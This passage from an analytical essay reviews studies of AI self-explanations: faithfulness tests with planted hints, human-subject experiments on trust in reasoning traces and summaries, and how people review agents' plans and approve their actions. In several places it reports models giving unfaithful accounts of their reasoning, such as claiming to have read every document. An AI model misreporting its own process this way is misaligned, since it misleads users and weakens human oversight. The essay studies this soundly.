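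Models are also sensitive to wording. Removing a comma can change an answer, and so can asking for an explanation. A planted hint adds a whole sentence, so some models may switch answers because the prompt changed rather than because of what the hint says. Zaman and Srivastava counted only switches to the hinted option, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some random switches will land on that option.

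Finally, altered inputs can be unnatural. If a researcher deletes every word that expresses a feeling from a film review, the model may still label the review as positive, or it may refuse to answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged label could mean the explanation was wrong to cite those words. But an answer can also stay the same when the explanation was right. In the contract example, the assistant may have taken the June date from clause 9, as it claimed. If someone deletes the clause, the assistant may take the same date from the manager's question instead, and the test would wrongly mark a faithful explanation as unfaithful.

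Mayne and colleagues avoided some of this by drawing their pairs from real records. They also point out that newer models follow planted hints less often. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time unless the prompt pushed it to use them. Tests based on planted hints stop working as models stop following the hints, and ignoring hints doesn't show that a model's explanations are faithful.

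These doubts make individual percentages hard to interpret, but they aren't evidence that the explanations are accurate. The main findings also come from methods with different weaknesses. Tests using inserted sentences, forced answers and predictions about real records all suggest that explanations carry some information about the model but leave out some of what affected its answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

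Defenders of model self-explanations can reply that people are no better at explaining themselves. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations often infer their reasons from common beliefs about what makes people choose things, rather than observing those reasons, so an outside observer would often give the same explanation.

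The parallel with Mayne and colleagues' experiment is close, because explanations by other models were nearly as informative there as the model's own. The parallel supports Fok and Weld's point that a sound argument can be useful even if it doesn't describe how anyone reached the answer.

The reply is weaker when the user needs an account of what was done. A paralegal may not know why one clause caught his eye, but he normally knows whether he opened the amendment, and he can lose his job for lying about it. The manager can't assume either is true of the assistant. The shoppers also couldn't see the effect of position, whereas in the experiment by Hao and colleagues the reason for leaving out Einstein was written plainly in the trace. And people who depend on human reports rarely rely on them alone, which is why auditors ask for receipts and courts ask for documents. If models misreport as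 people do, we have reason to treat their reports with the same caution.

### What perfect faithfulness would leave unsolved

An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the answer is right or wrong. The table shows the four combinations for the contract, whose amendment removed the right to cancel.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "No. The amendment removed the right to cancel." The model did take its answer from the amendment. | The same words, but the model answered "no" because contracts of this type rarely allow it. |
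| **Wrong answer** | "Yes. Clause 9 allows notice until 1 June." The model did take its answer from clause 9. | The same words, but the model took the date from the manager's question. |

Making every explanation faithful would eliminate the right-hand column and false claims such as "I read every amendment", where faithfulness matters most to the manager. Sarkar's addition to the critics' case, that the text has no real connection to the process it describes, would no longer apply.

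The objection about the user's task would remain even if the explanation were faithful. The manager would know that the answer came from clause 9, but not what the assistant might have missed or what the consequences of an invalid notice would be.

The objection about misplaced trust depends only partly on faithfulness. In the bottom left cell, the assistant describes its reasoning accurately but may still persuade the manager to send a useless notice. An explanation that was complete as well as faithful would protect her better, because it would include the guess that the amendment was about prices. She would still have to notice the guess and see why it mattered.

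The objection about measures would also still apply. The words in each row are the same, so a reader who rates how convincing they are can't tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. A perfect test of faithfulness could separate the columns, but it would give the same score to the right answer and the wrong answer in the left column.

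## Whether fluent explanations lead people to accept wrong answers

Researchers have tested how often models' self-explanations mislead people by showing them right and wrong answers, with different explanations or with none, and recording which answers they accept.

Palod and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people who read a model's default explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. They relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the model's text was inconsistent.

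*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can raise trust even when they offer little support for an answer. The assistant's citation of clause 9 could easily raise trust this way.

Readers may also fail to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with faithful ones.

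### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of language models' explanations. They wanted people to depend on the explanations, so they chose mathematics, physics and chemistry questions that participants would struggle to check, from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited online participants who had graduated from high school and knew the basics of these subjects but had little chance of solving most of the problems.

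There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement on top of a $3 fee. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation, or a two-sided explanation.

The prompt for the one-sided explanation told the model to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. A chat assistant asked only for its reasons may sometimes withdraw a wrong answer, so the one-sided explanations may be more misleading than those people ordinarily get.

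| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) | Judged correctly overall | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% | 64.0% |
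| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 72.4% |

The difference between the first two columns of figures measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the answer did little better than chance. All four kinds of explanation increased the difference, but people still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

### What the figures support

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they lead people to accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They say that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

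The figures don't support this conclusion about traces. People who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. Compared with people who saw a two-sided explanation, they accepted about seven points more of both the right and the wrong answers. The trace group was therefore more willing to accept answers than the two-sided group, but just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

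The two-sided, summary and trace groups all accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the trace group barely did. Palod and colleagues incorrectly write that only the two-sided group did.

The same problem affects their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They say that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it, but it was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. In the other groups, it ranged from 40.9% with two-sided explanations to 43.9% with one-sided ones.

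The worry about misplaced trust applies most to one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points but also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

All of these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and could easily be off by ten points. The appendix reports statistical tests that compare every other condition with the two-sided explanations:

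- The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone (p = 0.032).
- Accuracy with traces was practically the same as with two-sided explanations (p = 0.933).
- The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017).
- Two-sided explanations did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone (p = 0.156).

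The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two conditions had the same effect. Palod and colleagues made 15 such comparisons and don't mention correcting for that number, so one or two could fall below 0.05 by chance. In a simpler calculation in the same appendix, the estimated accuracy advantage of two-sided explanations over the answer alone is between −2.6 and 17 points.

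They didn't compare showing traces with showing the answer alone. But traces produced nearly the same result as two-sided explanations, so if that result is good evidence that two-sided explanations help, it is about equally good evidence that traces do.

Two-sided explanations may also work partly by making people more doubtful in general. Palod and colleagues give an example in which R1's answer is right. The argument against it lists mistakes someone could have made, such as mishandling a substitution, but doesn't identify any in the solution. A model could write a similar list about almost any answer. In a 2025 study they cite, several measures meant to improve how people rely on language models reduced over-reliance but didn't make reliance more appropriate overall.

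### Explanations that people find helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants gave the highest ratings to one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and the lowest to the traces, which were the only texts R1 had generated while producing its answer.

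When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. These figures imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't.

This doesn't prove that a helpful trace causes people to accept errors. People rated the trace after judging the answer, and may have called it helpful because it supported their judgment. The figures also imply that the answer was wrong about 56% of the time when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with 45% when they found it helpful. An unhelpful trace was therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, and people's doubts were partly justified. A summary or a polished explanation might remove this sign by being less confusing.

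People also seem to prefer formats that don't help them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or broke the problem into parts, but simpler step-by-step traces helped them check the reasoning better. With the preferred formats, participants more often reported errors in correct reasoning, yet they trusted these formats highly and were less willing to check them. Both can happen because a reader can misjudge individual steps and still have a favourable impression of the whole.

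### Summaries and full traces on a logic test

A larger experiment separates trust from performance more clearly. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten LSAT-style logic questions, with an AI chat window beside each one. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question and could ask it anything else. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right five times out of ten.

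One group saw only the AI's answer, a second saw the answer with a summary of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Their own estimate of this number | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
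| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust and enjoy using the AI more, but didn't improve their performance. The groups with and without summaries both used GPT-5, so the summary is the main difference between them. This is good evidence that a common form of explanation can raise trust without making people more accurate.

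This result is weaker evidence that summaries lead people to accept wrong answers, because total scores can hide two opposite effects, as in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The AI was right on half of the questions, so summaries could have made people accept more right answers and just as many more wrong ones without changing the average score.

People who saw the full trace did significantly worse than both other groups, but the trace may not have been the cause. This group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full traces aren't available. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but the smaller one may have given worse replies to follow-up questions. The extra button may also have affected the group's performance.

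Participants' own accounts suggest that many of them copied the AI's answers. About 35% of the full-trace group said they used the AI as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then checked it against the AI's, versus 29% in the summary group. The full-trace group's average score was also the closest to the AI's score of five.

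No group judged its own performance well, and people's estimates of their total score had almost no relation to the real total. Those who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Users who say they always check what an assistant tells them may therefore be no safer from wrong answers than those who don't say this.

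### Missing steps and a confident tone

An explanation can also contain its own errors, and readers find some much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had planted one of three kinds of error in the rest.

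In the contract example, an *omission* would be an explanation that never mentions the amendment. A *contradiction* would be saying that the amendment replaced clause 9 but that clause 9 still applies. A *hallucination* would be an invented clause.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, from 1 to 7 | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
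| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most people missed the omissions, even though the researchers had asked them directly whether the reasoning contained an error, a question that users of a chat assistant aren't normally asked. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who noticed one gave it an average of 1.99.

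This is a problem for the manager, whose assistant leaves out the amendment in three of its four explanations. Omissions were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in explanations from six models, at roughly 56% to 68%. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention.

Asking a second model to look for omissions would help only partly. When Park and colleagues asked models to find errors in general, the models found 31% of the omissions. Asking specifically for omissions raised this to 90%, but the models then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

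The researchers also varied the tone by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". People reported errors in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people examine the reasoning less closely. But these percentages seem to include the sound explanations as well as the flawed ones. Their average is close to the average for all four rows of the table and well below the average for the three kinds of error. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report an error whether or not there is one, which is different from making them worse at finding errors.

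The experiment measures how people respond to flawed reasoning, not whether they accept wrong answers. Moral verdicts often have no agreed right answer, and participants did not have to act on them. The experiment does identify the kind of flaw a persuasive explanation is most likely to hide.

### The fluency account

Fernandes and colleagues explain their results with research on *processing fluency*, the ease with which people take in information. On this account, readers can't directly sense whether a statement is true or whether they have understood it, so they judge both partly by how easy it is to read. Easy text therefore feels true and makes readers feel competent. Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fisher and Oppenheimer in which fluent explanations made people feel they understood more without improving their comprehension.

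Ease of reading is a poor guide to whether a language model's answer is correct. Palod and colleagues note that a model's false statements often have the same tone and fluency as its true ones. Ease of reading may be a reasonable guide when the writer is a person, because people tend to write less clearly about things they don't understand.

Some evidence fits the first half of the account, that fluent text inspires trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to heat maps, feature lists and similar displays. On five-point scales, the text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the displays more because they felt they understood them better. However, the text described displays about other systems rather than the model's own answers, and people rated their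 own understanding instead of being tested on it.

Fernandes and colleagues rely on a mediation analysis for the second half of the claim, that fluent text makes readers feel competent. This kind of analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They found that people who saw a trace or summary enjoyed the interaction more, and that people who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Trust didn't predict overestimation once they accounted for enjoyment. They infer that people took a pleasant interaction as a sign of doing well.

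This inference has two problems. The researchers measured enjoyment after the test, so people may have enjoyed it because they believed they had done well. Traces also didn't make people think they had scored higher. The three groups' estimates of their own scores were almost the same, and even people who saw no reasoning overestimated their scores by nearly two questions. The full-trace group overestimated by more because it answered fewer questions correctly.

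To test the fluency account directly, researchers would need to vary how easy an explanation is to read without changing its content. Neither Palod and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues did this. Park and colleagues came closest by changing the tone, but their confident wording didn't increase trust.

Explanations might also persuade people for a less worrying reason. If wrong answers are harder to argue for, a reader who can't check an answer may sensibly treat a detailed argument as some evidence for it. The results for traces fit this account fairly well, since people who read them accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The critics' worry applies more strongly to one-sided explanations, where the model has to argue convincingly even for a wrong answer.

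### When explanations make people more accurate

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues used language models to judge whether one member of a network, such as an online marketplace, would trust another, based on who already trusted whom. Twenty people answered 12 questions with and without the model's step-by-step explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

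A study of twenty people is too small to settle much, but its result doesn't have to conflict with the others. The effect of an explanation probably depends on how easily people can check it, how much they already know, and how often the model is wrong.

Explanations may have been easier to check in this study. If an explanation says that Ann trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carla, anyone who can see the network can look up both links. Similarly, people in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues could follow the highlighted path through the maze. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems that people could not check this way.

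The models that Wang and colleagues tested were also often right. On two large networks, one of them scored 0.85 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the questions in the user study were similar, most of the explanations supported correct answers, and believing them would have made people more accurate. The study would then provide little evidence about whether people could recognise wrong answers.

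The role of expertise is less straightforward. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew how to solve the problem before showing them an answer. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What people saw | Knew the answer at once | Thought they might solve it with more time | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
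| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without an explanation. Those who couldn't solve the problem did better with any kind of explanation than with none, although one-sided explanations helped them least. Even their best result was only 58.9%. These figures are rough because the roughly 200 judgements in each condition were split among three groups.

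A person's background may also be a poor predictor of what she can check. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before scored slightly lower than the others.

The best kind of explanation depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Palod et al. and Fernandes et al. both used an AI that was wrong half the time, which makes failures easy to detect in an experiment but favours explanations that make people doubtful. If the acceptance rates in Palod et al. held at other error rates, two-sided explanations would lead to more correct judgements than one-sided ones only when the model was right less than about 64% of the time. The results of Si et al., who studied different people and an older model, give a similar threshold of about 60%.

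Users of a reliable model would probably learn to accept more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones. If the model was right 95% of the time, someone who accepted everything would judge 95% of the answers correctly, while people who behaved as they did in this experiment would judge fewer than 75% correctly, whichever explanation they saw.

Counting correct judgements also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally serious, which they often aren't. Suppose the manager's assistant gives 1,000 answers about contracts, of which 50 are wrong. At the rates in the experiment, two-sided explanations would lead her to accept about six fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations, but also about 60 fewer right ones. If she rejected those right answers, she would lose a lot of good advice. But if she read the relevant amendment whenever she doubted an answer,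 at $40 of her time for each, the 66 extra checks would cost about $2,600, while a single invalid notice would cost the company $20,000.

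## Whether explanations serve the user's task

A manager who rightly rejects the answer about clause 9 still doesn't know whether her company can leave the contract or what to do next. The critics' first objection was that explanations neglect needs like these. Researchers have studied how well explanations help people make decisions with an AI's answer and approve an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

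### What people in different roles want explained

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), who are among the critics, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI systems, ranging from spam filters to military command systems. They report in *Explainable AI* that only about half of the interviewees always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The interviewees asked how a system works in general more often than why it made a particular decision. At least 11 wanted to know about the data a system uses or to see it handle more examples. They worried, for instance, that a system might have learned from data that didn't match the situation they were using it in.

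From these interviews, Hoffman and colleagues compiled a "playbook" of what people in each role want. The table gives a shortened version.

| Role | Wants explained | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| End user | How the system handles data, what each tool costs and gains her, what to do when something goes wrong | Freedom to try things out, access to developers |
| Lawyer | Biases, assumptions and limits, in terms she can pass on to clients | Access to developers and experienced practitioners |
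| Buyer | What data the system learned from, and whether it suits the data it will meet in use | Vendors who don't oversimplify |
| Project manager | Strengths and weaknesses, how the system will fit with others | Discussions with developers |
| Trainer | Unusual cases, and the signs that one is approaching | Enough understanding to teach others |
| Evaluator | How outputs depend on inputs | Access to developers when the system does something bizarre |
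| Policy maker | Limits and weaknesses | Demonstrations that include unusual cases |

Almost all the interviewees had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. The manager is an end user, but she may also have to justify the cancellation to her board. One interviewee said it was awkward to give a commander an answer without knowing how the system had produced it.

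When explanations fell short, the same interviewee would change one input at a time to see how the output changed, and sometimes did a separate analysis for comparison. Others asked the developers.

A language model can meet some of these wishes. Five interviewees complained that the explanations they received were always too superficial or too technical, and a user can ask a chat assistant for more or less detail. But explaining clause 9 in simpler words doesn't tell the manager how often the assistant overlooks amendments, and the assistant may have no record of this.

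*Explainable AI Reloaded* suggests getting such information from outside the model. In one example, an AI recommends a price to a salesman and lists the factors behind it, such as costs and sales targets. He offers that price and the client walks out. He might have decided differently if he had seen that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected the AI's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss during the pandemic. The paper also recommends showing users where a system is likely to fail, as a map of Wi-Fi dead zones helps people choose where to sit. Someone in the legal department would have to write a note saying that the assistant misses amendments, but it would help the manager more than a longer account of clause 9.

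The interviewees were mid-career or senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, and they mostly discussed systems older than today's chat assistants. Their answers show what experienced people say they want, which may differ from what would help them.

### Loan decisions with a conversational assistant

The case for dialogue is that a user can ask for the explanation her task requires. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided on their own, then saw a classifier's prediction and could change their decision. The classifier was right 70% of the time.

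One group received no explanations. The others could explore the same five kinds, including the features that mattered most, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and the prediction for an altered application. They did so in one of four ways:

- a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation
- a scripted conversation in which they chose questions from a menu
- a scripted conversation that also referred to the features they had named as reasons for their own first decision
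- a free conversation with an assistant based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

He and colleagues report how often people were right and how often they agreed with the classifier. Since it was right about seven of the ten applicants, these two averages also reveal how often people accepted its right and wrong predictions:

$$r = \frac{10(g+a)-3}{14}, \qquad w = \frac{10(g-a)+3}{6}$$

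Here $a$ is people's accuracy, $g$ is their rate of agreement with the classifier, and $r$ and $w$ are the shares of right and wrong predictions they accepted. The table includes the results of this calculation, which could be off by a point or two because the published averages are rounded.

| How people got explanations | Average time | Judged correctly | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
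|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 min | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Scripted conversation | 52 min | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| Scripted, with the user's own reasons | 45 min | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Free conversation | 62 min | 63% | 87% | 93% |

Explanations made people accept more of the classifier's predictions, both right and wrong. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and no group was as accurate on average as the classifier alone. People in the free conversation accepted a larger share of the wrong predictions than of the right ones.

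He and colleagues also looked at cases in which someone first judged an applicant correctly and the classifier then disagreed. People without explanations kept their correct judgement 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those with the dashboard and 11% for those with the free conversation.

Dialogue didn't clearly improve understanding either. According to the abstract it did, but there was no statistically significant difference between the dashboard and the scripted conversations. On the one objective measure, the free conversation did significantly worse than every other way of getting explanations. That measure compared the three features people gave as reasons for their own decision with the features that mattered most to the classifier. It is a poor test of understanding, because someone who understood the classifier but disagreed with it would name different features.

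People who used a scripted conversation did not feel they understood the system significantly better than people who used the dashboard. But people who felt they understood the system better tended to over-rely on it more. He et al. suspect that interactive explanations strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth.

This may be right, but a correlation can't establish it, and the results for trust don't fully fit it. People in the free conversation tended to trust the system slightly less than the other groups with explanations, yet they gave up their own correct judgements most often. They also spent about an hour on the study, so some may simply have been tired. The researchers added this condition after planning the rest of the experiment.

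The version that used people's own reasons is a modest test of fitting explanations to the user. Drawing on Miller's evaluative AI, it pointed out where a person's reasons differed from the classifier's. It didn't significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary script, but unlike Miller's proposal, it still gave people a recommendation.

Fitting an explanation to what someone already thinks can also backfire. If the manager says she is sure the company can cancel, an assistant that starts from that belief may look for support and find clause 9. The version in the experiment avoided this problem because its script included the points of disagreement.

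In the studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI, people used dialogue to answer set questions about a classifier and performed well. Participants in the loan study had to make decisions instead, and better access to explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

### Texts that suit the model better than the reader

Reasoning traces serve a purpose other than helping people follow a model's work. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared how well four kinds of text worked as training data for models with how easily people could follow them. The models answered questions about which facts were true at the same time, such as which two jobs a person held at once.

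The researchers trained four small models on correct answers paired with one of four things: DeepSeek R1's traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, or short reasoning that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's reasoning was among the least useful for training, although it was correct.

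Each of 100 people then read five examples of one kind of text and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they could follow each step without confusion. R1's traces scored 3.46, the post-hoc explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's reasoning 4.84. Readers also found the traces by far the most mentally demanding and frustrating.

So developers who choose traces by how much they help the model may end up with text that people struggle to use. A summary can make a trace readable, but that isn't enough to help people with their task. Participants in this study made no decisions, and summaries didn't improve performance in the logic test by Fernandes and colleagues.

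### From an answer to a plan

Suppose the manager's assistant is now an agent that can send messages and edit orders in the company's systems. It proposes to cancel the contract and asks her to approve the plan below. The right-hand column lists what she would need to know at each step.

| Proposed step | Reason the agent gives | What the manager needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a notice under clause 9 | The clause allows notice until 1 June | Whether a later document changes the clause |
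| Email the notice to the supplier | The deadline is close | Whether the contract accepts email, and what happens if the notice is invalid |
| Cancel next month's orders | The company won't need them | Whether she can restore them if the contract continues |
| Ask other suppliers for prices | The company needs a replacement | Whether this commits the company to anything |

The reasons are the same kind as those given for an answer, and they explain why a step makes sense if clause 9 still applies. But a plan is about the future, so the manager needs to know what the agent will do, what could go wrong at each step, and how she could recover. For example, she can delete a bad draft but can't take back an email that the supplier has read.

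Unlike an answer, a plan is something she can later compare with what the agent did. If the software keeps a record of the files the agent opened and the messages it sent, she can see whether it opened the amendment and where it sent the notice, rather than relying only on its claim that it checked every document. The record wouldn't show whether the agent understood the amendment. If the agent followed this plan exactly, the comparison would reveal no problem and the notice would still be invalid.

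### Reviewing plans before the agent acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people review an AI agent's plans. In a simulation, 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks. For each task, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into an action. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was good and three for which it was flawed.

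The study had four groups of about 60 people, which differed in two ways. Participants either could or couldn't edit the plan, and the agent either acted alone or let them approve, correct or replace each action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to lead to the right outcome.

Each range in the table gives one number for the group whose agent acted alone and one for the group that could correct the agent's actions. The distrust column covers only people who could not edit their plans, because editing could remove or add flaws.

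| Task | Agent's plan | Distrusted the plan | Right outcome, fixed plan | Right outcome, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% | 10–13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Set and change alarms | Good | 3–6% | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Book return flights | Good | 13–16% | 91–98% | 90–92% |
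| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6–23% | 3–22% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the good ones, so their trust did not distinguish flawed plans from good ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the task. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

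Some of this trust was reasonable. The credit card plan was imperfect, but it usually led to the right outcome, which was what the researchers had asked about. The currency plan, however, put both exchanges into one step, and because the agent could take only one action per step, it always left one of them out. The fixed plan always failed, yet at least 80% of people trusted it.

To spot this flaw, people had to know how the agent turned steps into actions, which they couldn't learn from the plan's wording. This is an example of the critics' argument that users need to know how a system fails. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step so that people can see what their edits would do.

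Editing plans helped slightly with the currency task, but it made the good plans worse on average, and the alarm task succeeded significantly less often when people could edit its plan. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Editing didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell which plans to trust, and reviewing plans and actions tired people and made them less confident.

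For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions got the right outcome in about 22% of cases instead of 5%, but most of them still missed the mistake. Across the whole study, about a third of the plans the researchers rated as good ended in a wrong result.

The study used an old model and pretend money. Its plans listed steps without reasons, so the study doesn't show whether stating the reasons would help. Reasons that revealed an assumption, such as "no later document changes clause 9", might give people something to check, but reasons that only defended each step could make a flawed plan even more convincing.

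### What developers do with coding agents

Software developers have the most experience of supervising agents, and many do more with a plan than read and approve it. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers describe building plans with agents to expose assumptions and missing details before work begins. Some gave the same plan to several agents and used their disagreements to find weak points. One wrote a "change contract" that listed the files the agent could change, the behaviour it should produce and what it must not touch. Developers also kept the plan visible while the agent worked, because they didn't trust it to retain the original instructions.

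Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also found developers planning with their agents. The 17 interviewees also set limits beforehand, watched the agents work and reviewed the results. This resembles what the critics call explaining to oneself, since the developers learn about the agent by questioning and testing it. But they also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct because it passed its tests. Most of them worked at Microsoft and all used agents at least weekly, so they probably knew more than most office workers about how agents fail.

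Users often take less care when approving a coding agent's individual actions than when reviewing its code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. This matters because reading a file or running a command can expose a password or delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

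In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that knowing about risks makes anyone careless, because people who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. But it gives little reason to expect a general warning to make people read each request.

More frequent requests may not help either. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

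When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. An explanation can describe these safeguards but can't replace them. Telling the manager that she can restore the cancelled orders helps only if the ordering system allows it.

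The manager could adapt the idea of a change contract. She might let the agent read the file and draft the notice, but not contact the supplier or change any orders until it has shown her every sentence in the amendments that deals with ending the contract. A good milestone is just before the email, because mistakes are easy to fix until then. If the software enforces the limit, it will hold even when the agent's reasons are wrong or unfaithful. She would still have to read the sentences, and the agent could still miss one.

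### Which questions current explanations answer

Hoffman and colleagues listed 14 questions that make people want an explanation. The table gives the evidence on the questions that matter most for an answer or a plan.

| The user's question | Explanation of an answer | Explained plan |
|---|---|---|
| What did it just do? | Partly, because the account may leave out what affected the answer | Yes, if she also has a record of its actions |
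| What will it do next? | No | In outline, though its actions may not match the plan |
| Why didn't it do something else? | If she asks, but the reply may be a new argument | The same |
| What if the input had been different? | Only if the system runs the altered case | Only if it can simulate the plan |
| What can't it do, and how do I avoid its failures? | Rarely | Rarely |
| What do I do if it is wrong? | Rarely | Only if the plan includes a way to recover |

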